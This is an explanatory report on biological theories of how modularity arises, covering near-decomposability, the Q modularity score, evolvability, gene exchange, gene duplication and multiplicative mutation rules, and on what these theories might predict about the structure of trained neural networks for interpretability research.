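# Biological theories of modularity and what they predict about trained neural networks

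## Modularity, how it is measured, and what a selection theorem would say

A system is modular if its parts work largely on their own. Living things are modular at nearly every scale. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews examples from protein structure, genetics and biological networks. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) lists eyes, hearts and livers among the modules that recur across the species of a class such as the mammals, often with surprisingly little change. Biologists have proposed several explanations for how organisms became modular, and some AI researchers now ask whether the same explanations apply to artificial neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs through layers of simple connected units. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strength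 of each connection.

*Evolution of Modularity*, a 2019 post by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, posed the puzzle behind much of this work. Biologists can fuse a piece of one protein to another protein, and the piece keeps its function. They can swap out a bacterium's receptor circuit to make it follow a different chemical gradient, or manipulate particular genes to turn a fly's antennae into legs. These changes would be unlikely to work if every part of an organism depended closely on every other part. Yet when engineers simulate evolution by copying, mutating and selecting candidate designs over many generations, the resulting designs usually lack such separable parts. The puzzle is what real evolution has that these simulations lack.

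The lack of modularity is fairly easy to explain. Kashtan, Mayo, Kalisky and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that non-modular solutions to a problem far outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts from a modular solution soon loses it, because there are so many ways to add a connection between two modules that one of them almost always raises fitness, and then another does. Selection for performance alone therefore tends to destroy modules, so the existence of a module such as the liver needs some further explanation.

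### What counts as a module

A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system. The economist Herbert Simon gave this idea a more exact form, which he called near-decomposability. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he illustrated it with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles hardly insulate at all. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, then after a few hours those within any one room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After a few days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

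Simon drew two propositions from cases like this: in the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others, and in the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, the room affects the one next door only through its average temperature, so a single thermometer describes it well enough.

A table can represent the same picture mathematically. Its entry for cubicles *i* and *j* is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. The analyst chooses ε, and fewer systems qualify as modular when it is smaller, so modularity is a matter of degree. Simon also remarked that vanishingly few conceivable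 systems have a table of this shape, although such systems are common in nature. This is close to the puzzle that Wentworth raised half a century later.

Simon's definition concerns how strongly parts interact, not what they are for, and the rooms in his building do not do different jobs. In biology the two questions are easily confused, because an organ is usually both a distinct lump of tissue and the place where a particular job gets done. The philosopher of biology Rasmus Winther tried to separate them. In *Varieties of Modules* (2001), he distinguished structural modules, such as the bones of an adult skeleton; developmental modules, such as the layers of embryonic cells that go on to form different tissues; and physiological modules, which biologists identify by their activity. He treated functional roles as a separate category. For instance, the eyes of insects and vertebrates serve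 the same function and develop under similar genetic control, but they are different structures that focus and adjust to light in quite different ways.

Even the boundaries between modules can depend on the kind of module being considered. Winther points out that the heart and the eye are separate structures in an adult vertebrate, but the embryonic tissue that gives rise to the heart also helps start the eye's development. The Laboratory for Systems Medicine, which keeps a reading list on modularity, reports that biologists still have no consensus on whether a module should be defined as a structural property, a dynamic one or both.

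Two terms are enough for neural networks. Structural modularity is modularity in the pattern of connections. Functional specialisation means that different parts do different jobs, whether or not the connections between them are sparse. A network can have either property without the other.

A person's two kidneys are structurally separate but not specialised, because they do the same work. An artificial network can have the reverse, specialised parts that are not structurally separate. For example, a network might start with two unconnected halves, one that recognises faces and one that recognises voices. Suppose we add an exact copy of a unit in the voice half, then connect the original and the copy to the same unit in the face half with strengths +1 and −1. Their signals always cancel, so the face half computes what it did before. If we repeat this across the network, the wiring becomes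 so dense that someone counting connections would find no division, even though the two halves still do separate jobs.

The example is contrived, but it illustrates that evidence about how a network is wired is not yet evidence about what its parts do. To find out what the parts do, researchers commonly use ablation, in which they disable or replace part of the network and see which abilities suffer.

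### Scoring a division of a network

Most of the biological studies of network modularity rely on a single number called Q, which comes from work by Mark Newman and others on communities in networks. To compute it, treat the system as a set of nodes joined by connections and propose a division of the nodes into modules. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance:

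Q = Σ ( l/m − (d/2m)² )

The sum runs over the modules. Here *m* is the number of connections in the whole network, *l* is the number inside a given module, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of that module's nodes. A node's degree is the number of connections that touch it.

The second term is the fraction of connections that would fall inside the module by chance. Cutting every connection in half leaves 2m loose ends, *d* of which belong to the module. If the loose ends are rejoined at random, the chance that a given end of a connection is in the module is d/2m, and the chance that both ends are is about (d/2m)². Because this term is subtracted, only the connections a module has beyond those expected by chance count toward its score.

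Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, so m = 7. If each triangle is a module, each has l = 3 internal connections, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so d = 7. Each module contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 3/7 − 1/4 = 5/28, so Q = 5/14, or about 0.36. Moving one end of the joining connection into the other triangle's module, which leaves modules of two and four nodes, lowers Q to 6/49, or about 0.12. Putting all six nodes into one module gives Q = 0, because the fraction of connections inside the module is 1 and the fraction expected by chance is also 1.

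People use "the Q of a network" to mean the score of the best division that a search can find. Dividing a network of *k* equal, unconnected parts into those parts gives a score of 1 − 1/*k*, which is 1/2 for two parts, so Q approaches 1 only when there are many modules.

Random networks score above zero when modularity is measured on the best division a search can find. If the division were fixed in advance, the chance term would bring a random network's score to about zero on average. But any random network has some regions that happen to be a little denser than others, and a search through thousands of possible divisions will find the one that best fits those accidents. The resulting score can be far above zero if the network has few connections.

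Sparse networks can have high Q without any real clusters. A ring of twelve nodes, each connected only to its two neighbours, is about as uniform as a network can be. Dividing it into three arcs of four nodes gives a contribution of 3/12 − (8/24)² per arc, so Q = 5/12, or about 0.42, which is higher than the score for the two triangles.

Kashtan and Alon, in a 2005 paper that introduced one of the main theories of modularity to be considered later, used a normalised score, Qm, to deal with this:

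Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average best score of networks with the same nodes and degrees but shuffled connections, and Qmax is the highest score that a network with those degrees could reach. Qm is 0 for a network no more modular than its shuffled counterparts and 1 for a network as modular as its degrees permit. For example, a network with a Q of 0.40, a Qrand of 0.30 and a Qmax of 0.50 has a Qm of 0.5. A raw Q is hard to interpret without Qrand and Qmax, so it is risky to compare the raw scores of two networks with different numbers of connections.

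### Two optimisers and a small test problem

Experiments on modularity produce networks in two quite different ways. One is a genetic algorithm, which scores each candidate in a population, copies the better ones more often, makes random changes to the copies and repeats. The only information it needs about a candidate is its score. For example, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. A mutation could add or remove a connection, or slightly change a connection's strength or a unit's threshold.

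Gradient descent, which produces practically all large modern networks, works on one network at a time. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every connection strength (or weight), the slope of the loss: how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The algorithm moves all the weights a small step downhill at once,

new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

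and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. There is no population and no random mutation, though in practice each step usually uses a random sample of the training data.

A genetic algorithm that adds and deletes connections leaves behind a wiring diagram, and Q applies to it directly. Ordinary gradient descent deletes no connections. In a standard layered network, every unit starts out connected to every unit in the next layer, and hardly any weight ends up at exactly zero, so counting connections would only recover the layout that the programmer chose. Researchers therefore assign each connection a strength, based on either the size of its weight or the correlation between the two units' activity, and compute Q from those strengths. Neither method is obviously right, and the cancelling signals in the face-and-voice network would make the results based on weight size completely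 misleading, which is one reason some researchers prefer other measures.

Much of the evidence comes from one small problem, the retina task, which Kashtan and Alon used in their 2005 experiments and Clune and colleagues later reused. The input is an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high, so its left and right halves have four pixels each. Each pixel is on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. Certain patterns in the left half count as a left object, and a slightly different set of patterns in the right half counts as a right object. The correct output is "true" when both objects are present under the goal "left AND right", and when at least one is present under "left OR right".

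In Clune and colleagues' version, the network has at most fourteen units between the eight inputs and the single output, and each weight must be −2, −1, 1 or 2. These limits allow about 10⁹⁰ different networks, too many to check one by one. A network's performance is the percentage of the 256 patterns that it classifies correctly. Which network the search finds depends on the optimiser and its objective.

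A person designing a network for this task would probably build it in three parts. One module reads the four left pixels and detects left objects, a second does the same on the right, and a small final part combines the two results. Each detector then has to classify only 16 patterns instead of 256. This design also allows the goal to switch between AND and OR by changing one number in the final part, with both detectors left as they are. Suppose each detector outputs +1 when its object is present and −1 when it is absent. The final unit adds these two values to a constant and outputs "true" if the total is at least zero. With a constant of −1, it outputs "true" only when both objects are present, which is AND. With a constant of +1, it outputs "true" when at least one is present, which is OR.

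The task is popular because structure and function can be checked separately. Clune and colleagues computed Q for the wiring. They then split each network in two at the division with the highest Q and checked whether the left and right pixels were in different halves. They also searched for units whose output by itself perfectly answered the left or the right subproblem. A network could have a high Q and still fail the other two tests.

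Clune and colleagues also tried a contrasting problem, in which the network has to detect whether four pixels are on, anywhere on the retina. They class this as non-modular because the answer depends on all eight inputs together. When they selected for few or short connections as well as for performance, Q was still higher than under selection for performance alone, though lower than on the retina task. So modular wiring can apparently appear without a modular problem. This example is less clear-cut than the kidneys, since a network could in principle count the left and right pixels in separate places and then add the counts, which would be a division of labour of a sort. But it is a good reason not to treat a high Q as proof that a network has divided its task into sensible parts.

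### Selection theorems

Experiments like these show what happened in particular runs. Wentworth wanted more general results. His *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses the term for results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. This report uses it slightly more broadly, for a result stating which structure a system must, or will probably, have if it was selected or trained under given conditions. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the idea, gives two non-biological examples of selection: an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and market traders who thrive or go bankrupt according to their results.

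One of Wentworth's examples, the Kelly criterion, comes from gambling. Suppose a large crowd of bettors repeatedly face the same bet at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning, and each stakes a fixed fraction of her remaining money. Those who stake everything have the highest expected winnings, but after ten rounds more than 99% of them are broke. Those who stake half lose about 3% per round in the long run. Those who stake a fifth get the best long-run growth, about 2% per round. After enough rounds, nearly all the money belongs to people who stake about a fifth, which is the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, whether or not the bettors intend this. The result follows from the conditions (repeated bets, with winnings reinvested), so an observer can predict how the surviving money will be bet without knowing anything about the bettors.

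A selection theorem applies only to systems that meet its conditions. Coherence theorems, another of Wentworth's examples, show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy beats it in every case. Wentworth concedes that neither the assumptions nor the conclusion quite fits real-world agents. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the theorems establish little about real systems without some further assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent does not value for its own sake.

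Modularity raises an additional difficulty because it is a property of a network's internal structure, whereas the Kelly result only specifies behaviour, namely the size of the bet. Two networks with identical behaviour can differ completely in how modular they are. For example, Clune and colleagues searched for the network that performed best on the retina task at each combination of modularity and connection cost, and they found perfect performers throughout that range, including networks with low modularity.

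A selection theorem for modularity would therefore have to identify something in the environment, the optimiser or the costs that favours modular solutions over non-modular ones that perform equally well. Showing that a modular solution exists, or even that it is a good one, would not be enough. The theorem's conclusion would also have to use some measure of modularity, and if that measure were Q, the theorem would have Q's weaknesses.

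A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups do AI safety research, set out to find such results. According to the project's page, *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, Wentworth mentored the team, and the work continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team published its first posts in April 2022, after about ten weeks of part-time work. They included a review of the biological theories and a report on a mostly failed attempt to replicate Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment.

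The team cared about modularity mainly because it could help with interpretability, the effort to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. People tend to understand complicated things in pieces, as when they explain how to tell a cat from a dog by describing whiskers and the shape of the face. If a network had separable parts that matched such pieces, a researcher could study one part at a time and then how the parts fit together. Without separable parts, understanding any one unit might require understanding all the rest.

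The hope that modularity will make trained networks easier to understand is reasonable, but it depends more on specialisation than on sparse wiring. Clune and colleagues assert that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand, and their drawings of retina networks with a visible left and right half are persuasive for networks that small. But those networks have only about twenty units, and the experimenters knew beforehand which two parts to look for. Nobody knows this for a large trained network, and the parts that an optimiser separates may not correspond to anything a person has a word for. The team also treated it as an open question whether modules, where they appear, match the concepts and subtasks that people would recognise.

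## Selection for evolvability, and explanations without selection for modules

One explanation for modules is that they make a population better at evolving. The best-known version of this idea is in Wagner and Altenberg's *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), which begins by noting that genetic algorithms sometimes find better designs than any engineer has and sometimes fail badly. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve working computer programs by mutating their code and keeping the best ones. He failed because each mutation effectively randomised what a program did. In 1992 Koza succeeded by storing each program as a tree of operations and recombining branches from different trees. Both methods relied on random change and selection, but they represented programs differently, which altered what a random change did to a program.

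The genotype-phenotype map is the rule by which genes give rise to traits, and it determines what a mutation does to an organism. Evolvability, a population's capacity to adapt quickly to new conditions, depends on this map because selection can only work with the improvements that mutations supply. Wagner and Altenberg therefore distinguished variation, the differences that exist among individuals today, from variability, their propensity to vary. Two populations with the same amount of variation today might differ greatly in their capacity to adapt.

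### Why limited pleiotropy should help

Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. It hinders adaptation because a mutation that improves one trait may damage another that was already well adapted.

A hypothetical bird has wings that are 2 units too short and 2 units too narrow, and legs that are the right length. Its total error is the sum of the squared errors, which starts at 2² + 2² + 0² = 8. The table lists what one mutation in each of four genes would do.

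| Mutated gene | Wing length | Wing width | Leg length | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +1 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| C | +1 | 0 | +2 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| D | 0 | +1 | −2 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 |

The mutation in A helps a lot. The mutations in C and D also improve the wings, but each does more harm to the legs than good to the wings, so selection removes it. A bird that had only genes like C and D could be stuck with poor wings even though many mutations would improve them. The mutation in B is harmful today, but if the bird ever needed longer legs, B could provide them without affecting the wings.

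Gene A is pleiotropic because it changes both the length and the width of the wing. Wagner and Altenberg's definition of modularity allows a gene to affect several traits. They called a map modular if pleiotropic effects fall mainly among traits that serve the same function. Biologists call this variational modularity. It describes the effects of mutations, so it differs from having few connections between the parts of the finished organism, although the two often occur together.

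Their best example was a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*. Halder and colleagues had switched this gene on in the wrong places and grown extra eyes on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. The eyes had corneas, pigment and photoreceptors, and they responded electrically to light. So a single genetic change could alter the eye's relationship to the rest of the body while leaving all the relationships inside the eye intact.

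Limbs are another example. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* cites flying vertebrates, whose wings and legs share an underlying structure but have adapted separately to flying and walking. Forelimb and hindlimb lengths usually vary together in mammals. Young and Hallgrimsson compared six species in 2005, and the bat was the only one in which they found no significant correlation.

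Separate developmental pathways do not guarantee that two traits can evolve separately. In Darwin's finches, beak length and beak depth appear to be separate modules, because a different developmental pathway controls each. The genetic correlation between them is only about 0.2 in one species, but it is about 0.5 and 0.8 in two others. Interbreeding between species may account for some of this.

Pleiotropy seems to be very common. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, an experimental study from 2020, cites genome-wide surveys suggesting that every gene may influence every trait to some extent. The study reconciles this with modularity by proposing that a mutation may have many effects, only a few of which matter for fitness in the conditions where it evolved. A mutation that looks modular in one environment could then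 be highly pleiotropic in another.

### Whether a modular map really is more evolvable

Biologists often study pleiotropy with a model that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930. It treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and fitness falls with distance from a single best point. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance in a random direction. In the simplest version, every mutation can affect every trait.

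If there are *n* traits, the mutation has size *r* and the organism is a distance *z* from the best point, then the chance that a mutation helps is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

x = r√n / 2z.

Suppose *r* is half of *z*. With 16 traits, *x* = 1 and about 16% of mutations help, while with 64, *x* = 2 and only about 2% do. As Lorenz and colleagues recount, Orr used this model to show that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/*n*. In a complex organism, favourable mutations are rarer and less likely to spread, and they bring smaller gains when they do.

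The cost of complexity remained even when Welch and Waxman divided the traits into modules and let each mutation affect only one module. Modularity sped up adaptation when a single trait was badly adapted, but it could slow it down when all the traits were equally badly adapted.

Suppose the 64 traits are divided into four modules of 16. If the whole error lies in one module, a mutation there affects only 16 traits, still at the full distance *z* from their best point, and its chance of helping rises from 2% to 16%. If the error is spread equally over the four modules, each module is only *z*/2 from its own best point. The value of x is then r√16 / z = 2, the same as without modules. So the advantage in the bird example depended on the legs already being right. Modularity helps when the environment requires changes to some functions but not others.

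Altenberg came to a similar view in his later essay. He proposed that the advantages people attribute to modularity depend on alignment between the directions in which mutations can change an organism and the directions in which selection favours change, rather than on modularity as such. A modular map may make this alignment easier to reach, but it isn't sufficient.

Hansen raised a different objection in 2003. If modularity limits the number of genes that affect each trait, fewer mutations can change that trait, so selection has less genetic variation to act on. *The relationship between pleiotropy and evolvability* (Pavlicev, Cheverud and Hansen) and *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability* (Pavlicev and Hansen, 2011) weigh this loss against the benefit of letting unrelated traits change independently. Hansen thought the most evolvable arrangement might often be an intermediate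 one, especially if different genes' side effects could compensate for each other, as those of genes C and D in the table do. Each mutation is harmful by itself, but a bird with both has longer, wider wings and legs of the original length, at a cost of only 2. However, both mutations have to end up in the same bird before selection removes either.

Modularity also changes which traits improve. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) compares two traits under different strengths of selection. Suppose selection on the second trait is four times as strong. If every mutation affects both traits, the second trait's distance from its optimum falls to a sixteenth by the time the first trait's distance has halved. If each mutation affects only one trait, the second trait slows down as it starts to use up its supply of useful mutations.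 The population then settles into a balance in which both distances shrink in proportion, and the second trait stays about a quarter as far from its optimum as the first. This result is for rare mutations, but Kim et al. also found a balance under other conditions.

A module can stop improving even when useful mutations are available. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment on *E. coli* with defects in their protein-making machinery, which selection sometimes failed to repair. A likely reason is that bacteria whose mutations in other modules were more valuable outcompeted the bacteria with repairs.

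### The objection that evolvability pays only later

Even if modular organisms evolve faster, evolution would not necessarily produce them. A gene that makes future mutations more useful gives most of its current carriers no benefit. Natural selection acts on present differences in survival and reproduction, so it is hard to see how it could favour a benefit that arrives many generations later.

Draghi and Wagner (2008) replied that selection can appear to anticipate the future because it adds up the results of the past. If environments tend to change in the ways they changed before, lineages that coped well with earlier changes will tend to cope well with later ones. On this view, whether the objection holds is "simply an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones".

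A related objection, which Draghi and Wagner attribute to Michael Lynch among others, is that only populations evolve, so a higher rate of evolution could spread only through competition between whole populations. They reply that a 1981 model by Wagner had already shown this reasoning to be faulty by tracking alleles, the alternative versions of a gene. An allele that makes useful mutations more likely will occur more often in the same individual as a useful mutation, and it can then spread along with that mutation.

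This shows that selection for evolvability can occur within a population, but it may be weak. The allele benefits only when a useful mutation arises beside it, which is rare, and in sexual organisms the two can soon be separated as genes are shuffled between generations. Any immediate disadvantage of the modular arrangement, however, applies in every generation. Even so, Kim and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that modularity can increase evolvability and that this indirect, "second-order" selection can favour modularity, though they consider the theory incomplete.

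Several other routes avoid the problem by giving modularity a more immediate benefit. One starts from genetic variants that alter how strongly two traits vary together without altering the average of either. Biologists have found variants that change how closely the lengths of long bones follow body size. Suppose that one variant gives wing and leg length a correlation of 0.7 and another gives a correlation of 0, and that an environment favours birds whose wings are long relative to their legs. The quantity under selection is wing length minus leg length, and with each trait in units of its standard deviation, its variance is

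2 × (1 − correlation).

The difference between wing length and leg length has a variance of 0.6 in birds with the first variant, which ties the traits together, and 2 in birds with the second, which separates them. If only birds with a difference of at least 1.5 survive, about 3% of birds with the first variant survive, compared with about 14% of birds with the second. The second variant therefore spreads immediately, and the population becomes more modular as a side effect. If the environment had instead favoured birds with both long wings and long legs, selection would have favoured the first variant. Selection on the present generation can therefore group traits according to how they need to change. This selection would be stronger if goals changed but the same subgoals kept recurring.

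Selection can favor robustness even though evolution doesn't aim to reduce damage, any more than it aims to speed up adaptation. Mutations that affect more traits tend to do more harm, so selection against harmful effects can gradually remove the side effects that a change to one function has on others. In a simulation of folding RNA molecules, Ancel and Fontana selected for molecules whose shapes resisted disturbance, and the molecules also became more modular.

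Early attempts to simulate the evolution of variational modularity with standard quantitative genetics models failed. This suggests that selection might produce modularity only if mutation or development works in particular ways.

### When organisms exchange genes

Horizontal gene transfer, in which many bacteria pick up DNA from other individuals, could provide some of that help. Foreign DNA is more likely to be useful if it works without the rest of the genome it came from. Rainey and Cooper suggested that this could favour modularity directly. If the genes needed to live in an unoccupied niche arrive from elsewhere, the cells best able to accommodate them benefit immediately.

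Sun and Deem (2007), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, built a general model of gene exchange. Each individual is a protein-like sequence of 120 positions. A separate table, the structure, specifies which pairs of positions interact. Apart from neighbouring positions, which always interact, every structure has exactly 346 connections, so evolution can move connections around but can't add or remove them. The fitness of a sequence depends on its energy, with lower being better:

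H = constant × Σ σᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) Δᵢⱼ

Here Δᵢⱼ is 1 if positions *i* and *j* interact and 0 otherwise, and σᵢⱼ is a random number that depends on which amino acids, sᵢ and sⱼ, occupy those positions. The random numbers represent the environment, and the model redraws some fraction of them when the environment changes. They favor conflicting choices of amino acids, which makes good sequences hard to find.

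In every round of the simulation, the sequences mutate and swap blocks of ten positions, and the fitter half reproduce. The environment changes about every twenty rounds. The structures change far more slowly. There are 300 of them, each with its own population of 1,000 sequences, and they compete on the fitness of their sequences averaged over 10,000 environmental changes. Only the best 5% of structures survive.

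Sun and Deem measured modularity by counting connections inside the twelve blocks of ten positions. A random structure has about 22 of its 346 connections there. The count rose steadily when the environment changed and sequences swapped blocks, but stayed near 22 if either condition was missing. It rose faster when the changes were more severe or more frequent, unless the environment changed more often than once in five rounds, which was too fast for the sequences to adapt. The count also rose when swaps had random lengths and starting points.

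A block that worked well in one sequence will probably work well in another if its ten positions interact mainly with each other, but if they interact mainly with positions outside the block, its value depends on positions that don't move with it. Swapping good blocks is therefore an efficient way to adapt to a new environment only when the structure is modular. Modularity never became complete, because random changes to the structures kept scattering connections.

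The model supports the claim that modules help gene-exchanging populations adapt. It is weaker evidence against the objection that evolvability helps only later, because Sun and Deem made structures compete on their average success over thousands of environmental changes. A structure that slows adaptation therefore can't win through a slight immediate advantage. The dispute is over whether selection in real populations acts on such long-term success.

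Lorenz, Deem and colleagues report some support from other simulations. Misevic and colleagues evolved self-copying computer programs and found that those that reproduced sexually, combining genetic material from two parents, had more modular genomes. An earlier model by Lipson and colleagues seemed to produce modularity from a changing environment alone. But Gardner and Zuidema showed that selection acted directly on the quantity Lipson's team used as a sign of modularity, so its increase was not good evidence that selection had favoured modularity.

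### Gene duplication and genetic drift

Modules might also appear without any advantage at all. Solé and Valverde are among the researchers who have proposed that gene duplication could produce them. Their kind of model starts with a network in which nodes are proteins and connections are physical interactions between proteins. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a protein at random and copy it, together with all its connections.
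2. Delete each of the copy's connections with some probability δ.
3. Add new connections to the copy with some probability α.

The model copies a protein's interactions because a duplicated gene at first makes an identical protein, which can bind to the same partners. Only the copy changes, on the assumption that selection preserves the original's function. Repeated copying produces groups of related proteins that share many partners. With suitable values of δ and α, the resulting networks resemble the protein network of yeast, including its modular structure, even though the simulation does not select for modularity.

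Modules appear only when the rates δ and α are in a fairly narrow range, and the model doesn't explain why real organisms would be in that range. Solé and Fernandez suggested that selection may have tuned the rates to keep networks sparse but connected. If so, selection is part of the explanation, but it acts on sparseness and the modules are a by-product. The basic model also leaves out what the proteins do, so it can account for structural modularity but not for functional specialisation.

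Lorenz and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that duplication explains modules. A study of *E. coli* found that most of its transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, came from other organisms by gene transfer rather than by duplication. Duplication also doesn't explain why modules persist once they appear. Soyer added selection to a duplication model by requiring a signalling pathway to respond to two different signals. Modules appeared, but they were hard to maintain because the pathway drifted toward equally fit non-modular versions.

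Force and colleagues (2005) described another route, in which a gene's single function splits into two. In their model, a gene has to be active in two tissues, and a stretch of DNA controls when it is active. This control region can have a binding site A for a protein present in both tissues, a site B for a protein present only in the first, and a site C for a protein present only in the second. The region works if it has A, or if it has both B and C, so five of the eight possible combinations of sites work equally well.

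A gene active in two tissues might start with a single control site, A, that switches it on in both. Random mutations could then add site B, which works in one tissue, and site C, which works in the other. The gene's activity stays the same because A already works in both. Once B and C are in place, a mutation that destroys A also leaves the gene's activity unchanged, but separate sites now control it in the two tissues. If the gene is later duplicated, one copy can lose B and the other can lose C, leaving two genes that are each active in one tissue. Mice and zebrafish show what the result might look like. The mouse gene *engrailed 1* is active in both the limbs and the hindbrain, while zebrafish have two versions, one active in the hindbrain and the other in the developing fin.

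None of these steps needs selection for modularity. Genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene variants, can complete the change in a small population in a reasonable time. But drift can undo the change just as easily, and the split is not the most likely outcome. In a large population, the version with B and C but not A settles at a frequency of only 10% to 20%. That is a weak explanation by itself, but a variant that common is available for selection to favor if independent control ever becomes useful, so drift may be better at supplying modular variants than at establishing them.

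### Mutations that add and mutations that multiply

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, looked for the missing ingredient in the mutations themselves. Most simulations of evolution mutate the strength of an interaction by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues call this a sum rule and compare it with a product rule, which multiplies the strength by a random number:

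sum rule: new strength = old strength + a random number centred on 0

product rule: new strength = old strength × a random number centred on 1

They argue that the product rule is closer to biology. Mutations change the bonds that hold two molecules together, and the effects of several mutations on the binding energy roughly add up. But binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength. Experiments on enzymes and DNA-binding proteins approximately fit this pattern.

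The two rules behave very differently near zero. Suppose the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1. Both rules typically change an interaction of strength 1 by about 0.1. For an interaction of strength 0.01, the sum rule still makes a change of about 0.1, ten times the interaction's own size, so the interaction is unlikely to remain weak. The product rule changes it by only about 0.001. To get back to strength 1, it would have to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 48 successive increases of 10%. An interaction of exactly zero stays at zero under the product rule.

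The product rule can also have a downward bias. For example, if multiplying by 0.5 and multiplying by 1.5 are equally likely, an interaction that undergoes both ends up at 75% of its original strength. Friedlander and colleagues got similar results without this bias, when halving and doubling were equally likely, because an interaction that becomes weak during selection still tends to remain weak.

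Their simplest demonstration has only two strengths, *x* and *y*, and a fitness of −(x + y − 1)², which is maximal everywhere on the line x + y = 1. Populations reached this line under both rules. They then spread out along it under the sum rule, but under the product rule they gathered near its two ends, where either *x* or *y* is close to zero. The mutations alone determined which of these equally fit solutions the populations reached.

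To study modularity, they used a model with two layers. A table of numbers B describes how signals affect a set of transcription factors, and a second table A describes how those factors affect a set of genes. The combined effect of signals on genes is the matrix product AB, and fitness measures how close this is to a goal G:

F = −‖AB − G‖²

where the bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. A goal is modular if each small group of signals should affect its own group of genes and no others. In *E. coli*, for example, the sugar lactose affects one set of genes and DNA damage affects another, with little crosstalk.

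A network can meet a modular goal without being modular. Suppose there are two signals and two genes, and each signal should affect only its own gene, with a strength of 1. If A has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and B has the rows (½, 0) and (0, 1), the network meets this goal with two entirely separate pathways. It also meets the goal if A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and B has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). In that case every signal affects every transcription factor and every factor affects every gene, but the unwanted effects cancel exactly. Non-modular solutions like this one vastly outnumber the modular ones.

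Friedlander and colleagues found that populations of 500 networks reached the goal under both rules, but their solutions were modular only under the product rule. When the goal had larger blocks, with several signals and genes in each, both tables developed the same blocks. Modularity did not require goals that changed over time or a penalty for each connection, although the researchers expected that either would strengthen the effect.

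When the goal was not modular, the product rule still removed as many interactions as it could. For a goal table with *D* rows, *D* columns and no zero entries, the two tables together can contain at most D² − D zeros without losing accuracy. The simulations reached this limit, which for *D* = 3 means six zeros among eighteen entries. The resulting networks were sparse but not modular, because the mutation rule favored dropping connections, while the goal determined whether the remaining ones formed modules.

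The sum rule can also produce sparse networks if no interaction is allowed to be negative, because the network then can't cancel an unwanted effect and has to avoid producing it. Friedlander and colleagues regard this as a special case, since real biological networks contain both activation and inhibition. Selection also must not be too strict for modularity to evolve. A population sometimes has to pass through slightly worse networks to reach a modular one, and very strict selection removes those intermediate networks.

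The results held across a wide range of mutation sizes and three methods of selection. The time to reach a modular solution grew only slightly faster than the size of the tables, roughly as D^1.2. However, the largest tables in that test were ten by ten, and the model is linear, so it only adds and multiplies. Friedlander and colleagues believe the mechanism is more general. Wherever many combinations of strengths produce the same optimal traits, they expect evolution under the sum rule to drift among those combinations, and evolution under the product rule to settle where as many strengths as possible are near zero. That would be close to a selection theorem, since it predicts internal structure from the mutation rule and the goal, but outside their simplest models they have an argument supported by simulations rather than a proof.

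If Friedlander and colleagues are right, simulated evolution rarely produces modules partly because programmers simulate mutations by adding random numbers to existing values, whereas natural mutations multiply those values. The distinction also matters for gradient descent, which adds its changes to the weights, though those changes are not random. The idea would be hard to test in living things because nobody can make an organism's mutations additive. Friedlander and colleagues could think of no tests other than computer simulations and experiments with electronic or mechanical devices.

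## Goals that change while their subgoals stay the same

Friedlander and colleagues kept the goal fixed and changed how mutations work. An earlier and better-known theory changes the goal instead. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that organisms are modular because their environments keep presenting them with the same problems in new combinations. They used the term "modularly varying goals" for a sequence of goals that each combine the same subgoals in a different way.

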